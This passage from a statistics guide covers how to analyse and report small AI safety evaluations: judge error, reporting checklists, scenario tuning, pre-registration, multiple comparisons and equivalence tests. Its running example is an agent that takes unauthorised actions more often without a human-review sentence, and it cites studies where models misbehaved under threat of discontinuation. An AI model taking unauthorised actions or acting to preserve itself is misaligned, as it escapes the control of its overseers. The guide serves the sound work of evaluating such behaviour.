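human grades. For 30 human grades, 300 trials and an r² of 0.4, that is 47. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human grades per condition, with 15 as the minimum.

The 40-run example has only 20 runs per condition. Grading 15 of those 20 by hand and using a good judge (r² of 0.6) for the rest would be worth fewer than 18 human grades. It is better for people to grade all 40 transcripts, preferably without knowing which condition each came from. Arawjo's software can't apply this correction to the example, because it requires at least 50 trials to do so and can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs.

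The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a different approach, which puts the grader into the regression as a predictor. With g equal to 1 for a grade from a language model and 0 for one from a human, the model could be

log(q / (1 − q)) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂g + b₃xg

The slope b₂ measures whether the judge is harsher than humans, and b₃ measures whether its harshness differs between conditions. *Skewed Score* (2025), the source of this model, extends it to judges that favour long answers or their own outputs. Its examples all use simulated data. Because b₃ is an interaction, a small evaluation of 40 runs can't estimate it precisely enough to be useful.

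Published intervals rarely include grading error. Kouzy and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-mini, on 88 pilot conversations, and its overall rating matched the human consensus in 72.7% of them. The humans often disagreed with each other too. If the judge wrongly flagged 10 percentage points more of the safe responses under one framing than under the other, that alone would produce the whole gap between 5.1% and 14.4%, although the effect of framing may well be real. Widening the interval for clustering doesn't address this possibility; only more human grades under both framings would address it.

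## How to report a small pass/fail evaluation

Most papers that introduce a language-model benchmark report no statistical uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched the proceedings of six major conferences up to 2024 and narrowed 2,189 candidate articles to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then read those articles. About 71 of them (16.0%, the figure Arawjo cites) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

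That 16% figure is only a rough guide to safety evaluations. The sample leaves out reports that companies publish themselves, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged a moderate 0.52 across all questions. The 16% also includes any papers that used an unsuitable method, so the share with a sound analysis is probably lower.

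In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found similar gaps in three company reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies had used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it. None of the three said concretely what result would have changed its conclusions.

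### What the new guidance asks for

Reed and colleagues took their checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability. It covers the number of test items, the number of runs, measures of uncertainty, how the developer checked the graders, which results would falsify the conclusion, and whether the developer registered those results in advance. All of these apply equally well to a few dozen agent runs.

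Government guidance is newer and mostly voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results. Arawjo notes that NIST asks for confidence intervals in the guide. In separate work on statistical models, NIST wants evaluators to state whether a result describes the fixed test questions or the wider set of similar questions, and to disclose the assumptions behind the analysis. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment a further draft on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

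In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department ISED, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. The institute doesn't name its method, but those limits match the Wilson interval, while the Wald formula would give 76% to 90%. It describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions, which is a common misreading. The score from a repeat of the same size would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six. The institute also asks evaluators to disclose how far people audited automated grades and their own relationship with the developer.

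Arawjo fairly complains that such guidance calls for intervals without specifying which methods suit small samples. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does not cover tests of how models tend to behave or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. An evaluator with 40 agent runs therefore has to assemble a standard from several documents.

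### What a report has to contain

The table applies the main items to the 40-run example. The last column gives a reason for each, using results from the same data.

| Item | In the 40-run example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 8 failures in 20 unreviewed runs, 3 in 20 reviewed | They can recalculate the rates and ratios |
| Unit of analysis | Eight scenarios, four per condition, five runs each | Forty separate scenarios would give stronger evidence |
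| Selection and exclusions | How the evaluator wrote the scenarios, and which runs are missing | Missing runs can create or hide a difference |
| Coding | Failure is a completed unauthorised action; reviewed runs are the reference | Other codings turn 3.78 into 0.26 or 1.94 |
| Absolute rates | 40% and 15% | Rates of 3.7% and 1% have the same odds ratio |
| Interval method | t-interval on the eight scenario rates | The interval is −25 to +75 points, against −3 to +48 if the runs were independent |
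| Penalty or prior | None | Firth's method gives 3.40, and a strong prior gives 1.8 |
| Sensitivity checks | Regrade one run; change the definition of failure | One reviewed failure regraded as a pass gives 6.0 |

Total counts are not quite enough, because a reader who knows only "8 of 20" and "3 of 20" can't tell that two scenarios produced seven of the eight unreviewed failures. Listing the number of failures in each scenario takes one line and lets anyone redo the whole analysis.

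The report should also give the number of runs started, because readers need it to calculate how exclusions could affect the results. Suppose the evaluator had started 22 reviewed runs and dropped two that reached a time limit. If both would have ended in failure, including them would raise the reviewed failure rate to 5 in 22, or 23%, and lower the odds ratio from 3.78 to 2.27.

Some details, such as a working attack, may be unsafe to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving these to an independent body and printing its statement in the report. Failure counts are rarely dangerous to publish, so keeping the scenarios secret is a poor reason to omit the counts.

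### Scenarios tuned until the agent fails

The way evaluators develop scenarios can bias the comparison before the main test begins. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues had to modify their scenarios until failures appeared. They warn of circular analysis, in which researchers tune a scenario to produce a behaviour and then use the same scenario to test its cause.

Their example starts with a scenario that includes a threat to discontinue the model. The model behaves well, so the researchers keep changing the scenario until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. This drop alone doesn't show that the model was protecting itself. Regression to the mean made some drop likely even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers had picked the version that produced the most misbehaviour with the threat present.

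In the 40-run setting, suppose the agent's true failure rate is 15% under every wording, with or without the review sentence. The evaluator tries ten wordings without the review sentence, running each 20 times, and keeps the one with the most failures. On average, that wording has 5.6 failures, a rate of 28%. The evaluator then adds the review sentence, runs the same wording 20 more times and gets 3 failures on average. The review sentence appears to prevent 13 failures per 100 runs, although it has no effect.

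Discarding the tuning runs and testing both conditions again fixes this version of the problem, because the unreviewed rate returns to 15%. The problem remains when wordings really differ, because a wording might provoke failures only in the exact setting where the evaluator tuned it. Almost any change to that setting, even an irrelevant one, could then make the failures rarer.

Järviniemi and colleagues used two safeguards when testing changes to a scenario. They ran each change under randomly chosen combinations of their 12 features and looked for a higher average failure rate, instead of tuning the combination they most expected to fail. They also chose the models at random, so that the scenarios would not be tailored to one model. The equivalent for the 40-run example is to tune the scenarios on an even mix of reviewed and unreviewed runs, then freeze them and collect new data.

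They think these measures protect their main findings about which features matter more, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well the measures worked. The measures also don't make the scenarios more like ordinary use. A report can at least show how much tuning took place. In its guide, the international network asks evaluators to document every iteration of a tuned protocol, including what they changed, why, and how the results differed.

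### Decisions to make before the first run

Pre-registration means publishing a dated analysis plan before collecting the data. For a small evaluation, one page is enough. The plan should define a failure and state the main comparison, the number of runs, the reasons for excluding a run, how runs will be coded, and the statistical method. Readers can then tell a planned test from one that the evaluator chose after seeing the results.

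Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", though Järviniemi and colleagues also registered their study. A registered plan can still change. Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised that they did not measure a safety property. Gringras kept them as a control and added a proper sycophancy test in a dated addendum. A later experiment on question format was not in the original plan, so Gringras labels it exploratory, even though its design was fixed before data collection.

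The plan also needs a stopping rule. Suppose an evaluator tests for a difference after 40 runs and, if the result is not significant, adds another 40 and tests again. With a 5% cutoff each time, the chance of a false alarm is about 8% in large samples. With five evenly spaced tests, it is about 14%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who wants to be able to stop early can plan five tests with a cutoff of about 1.6% for each, or use a sequential test.

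Testing several features raises the false-alarm rate in the same way. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, no matter how the tests are related. Suppose the evaluator treated the 40 runs as independent and tested three features: the review sentence, a threat to replace the agent, and task length.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on.
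3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.

| Feature | p-value | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, per doubling | 0.035 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Review sentence | 0.073 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Threat to replace the agent | 0.073 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Task length was significant on its own but not after the correction. Without the third step, the threat would look stronger than the review sentence even though the evidence for both is the same, as the last row shows.

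The number of tests has to include every comparison the evaluator made, even those missing from the report. Chandrahas illustrates this with nine models' published scores on a 14,042-question benchmark. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, all with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

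Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power, which is already low in a small evaluation. A single main comparison named in advance needs no correction, and the report can state how many exploratory comparisons were also made.

### Wording a null result

If the main comparison is not significant, the evaluator cannot conclude that review had no effect. "We found no significant effect of review" is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that there was none. It is clearer to say which effects remain possible, in this case that the agent might fail anywhere from 25 percentage points less often to 75 points more often without the review sentence. The evaluator can then call the result inconclusive.

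Phrases such as "approached significance" wrongly suggest that a p-value of 0.07 is moving toward 0.05. If there is no real difference, more runs will usually increase it.

To claim that two conditions are practically the same, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies within a margin on either side of zero. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the true difference is below the upper margin and whether it is above the lower margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the evaluator may claim equivalence. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

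With an ordinary significance test, a small study usually finds no significant difference, which can be mistaken for evidence of equivalence. An equivalence test makes that claim harder to support when there is little data.

A small estimated effect is not enough to show equivalence, as two of Gringras's results illustrate. The ReAct scaffold's effect of 0.8 points passed the equivalence test with a 2-point margin because about 15,000 responses per condition made the estimate precise. In a much smaller experiment, changing the question format lowered scores on the factual-recall control by 1.0 point. This difference was not significant, but Gringras explicitly does not claim equivalence.

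### Why 40 runs cannot establish equivalence

The next table gives 90% Newcombe intervals for several possible results with 20 runs per condition. The intervals treat the runs as independent, which can make the evaluation look more precise than it is.

| Unreviewed failures | Reviewed failures | 90% interval (points) | Margin needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | +2 to +45 | 45 |
| 5 | 5 | −22 to +22 | 22 |
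| 3 | 3 | −19 to +19 | 19 |
| 0 | 0 | −12 to +12 | 12 |

From the observed result, the evaluator could claim equivalence only within a margin of 45 percentage points, which would treat failure rates of 15% and 59% as practically the same. Allowing for the shared scenarios widens the 90% interval, which then runs from −15 to +65 points. Even with no failures in either condition, the evaluator could not have claimed equivalence within 10 points.

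The evaluator could have known this beforehand. If both true failure rates are p and the margin is δ, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence takes approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

independent runs per condition. At a failure rate of 15%, that is about 220 runs for a margin of 10 points, 870 for 5 points and 5,500 for 2 points. With 20 runs, the margin would have to be 33 points. A few dozen runs can reveal a very large difference, but they can't show that a safeguard is unnecessary.

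### A results paragraph, rewritten

Here is a poor report of the 40-run example:

> Unreviewed agents are 3.8 times more likely to misbehave. Across 40 trials, removing human oversight increased unsafe behaviour (OR = 3.78, p = 0.07), an effect that approached significance. Developers should not deploy agents without human review.

A sound version needs facts that the totals don't contain. Suppose the evaluator assigned the scenarios to conditions at random, fixed the number of runs in advance, and tuned the scenarios on separate runs from both conditions. The report could then read:

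> One agent completed 40 runs in scenarios that offered a chance to take an unauthorised action. Its instructions included a sentence about human review in one condition and not in the other. The evaluator tuned eight scenarios on separate runs from both conditions, assigned four at random to each condition, and ran each five times. The evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance and excluded none. Two people graded every transcript with the instructions hidden. The agent took an unauthorised action in 8 of 20 runs without the sentence (40%; 4, 3, 1 and 0 of five in the four scenarios) and in 3 of 20 with it (15%; 2, 1, 0 and 0 of five). The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −25 to +75 (t-test on the eight scenario rates, p = 0.27). A logistic regression with no penalty or prior, and with the runs that included the sentence as the reference category, gives an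 odds ratio of 3.78. Its cluster-robust 95% interval, with a small-sample correction, is 0.28 to 52. Treating the runs as independent would narrow the interval for the difference to −3 to +48 points (Newcombe's method), which still includes zero. The result does not establish that the sentence changes the agent's behaviour, and it does not rule out a large effect.

| Poor wording | What changed, and why |
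|---|---|
| "Unreviewed agents" | The evaluator tested one agent, so the new version describes one agent |
| "3.8 times more likely" | 3.78 is a ratio of odds. The agent failed 2.67 times as often, and the two rates make this plain |
| "Misbehave" | The new version names the act that counted as a failure |
| "Across 40 trials" | The 40 runs came from eight scenarios, and the new analysis allows for this |
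| "Removing human oversight increased" | The evaluator changed a sentence in the instructions, not the oversight itself, and the data do not establish an increase |
| "p = 0.07" | This came from an unnamed test that assumed independent runs. The new version names its test and adds an interval |
| "Approached significance" | "Inconclusive" describes the evidence without hinting at a hidden effect |

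The new version also drops the advice to developers, because these 40 runs don't justify either requiring human review or removing it. Developers may have other good reasons to require it, such as the damage a single unauthorised action could do.
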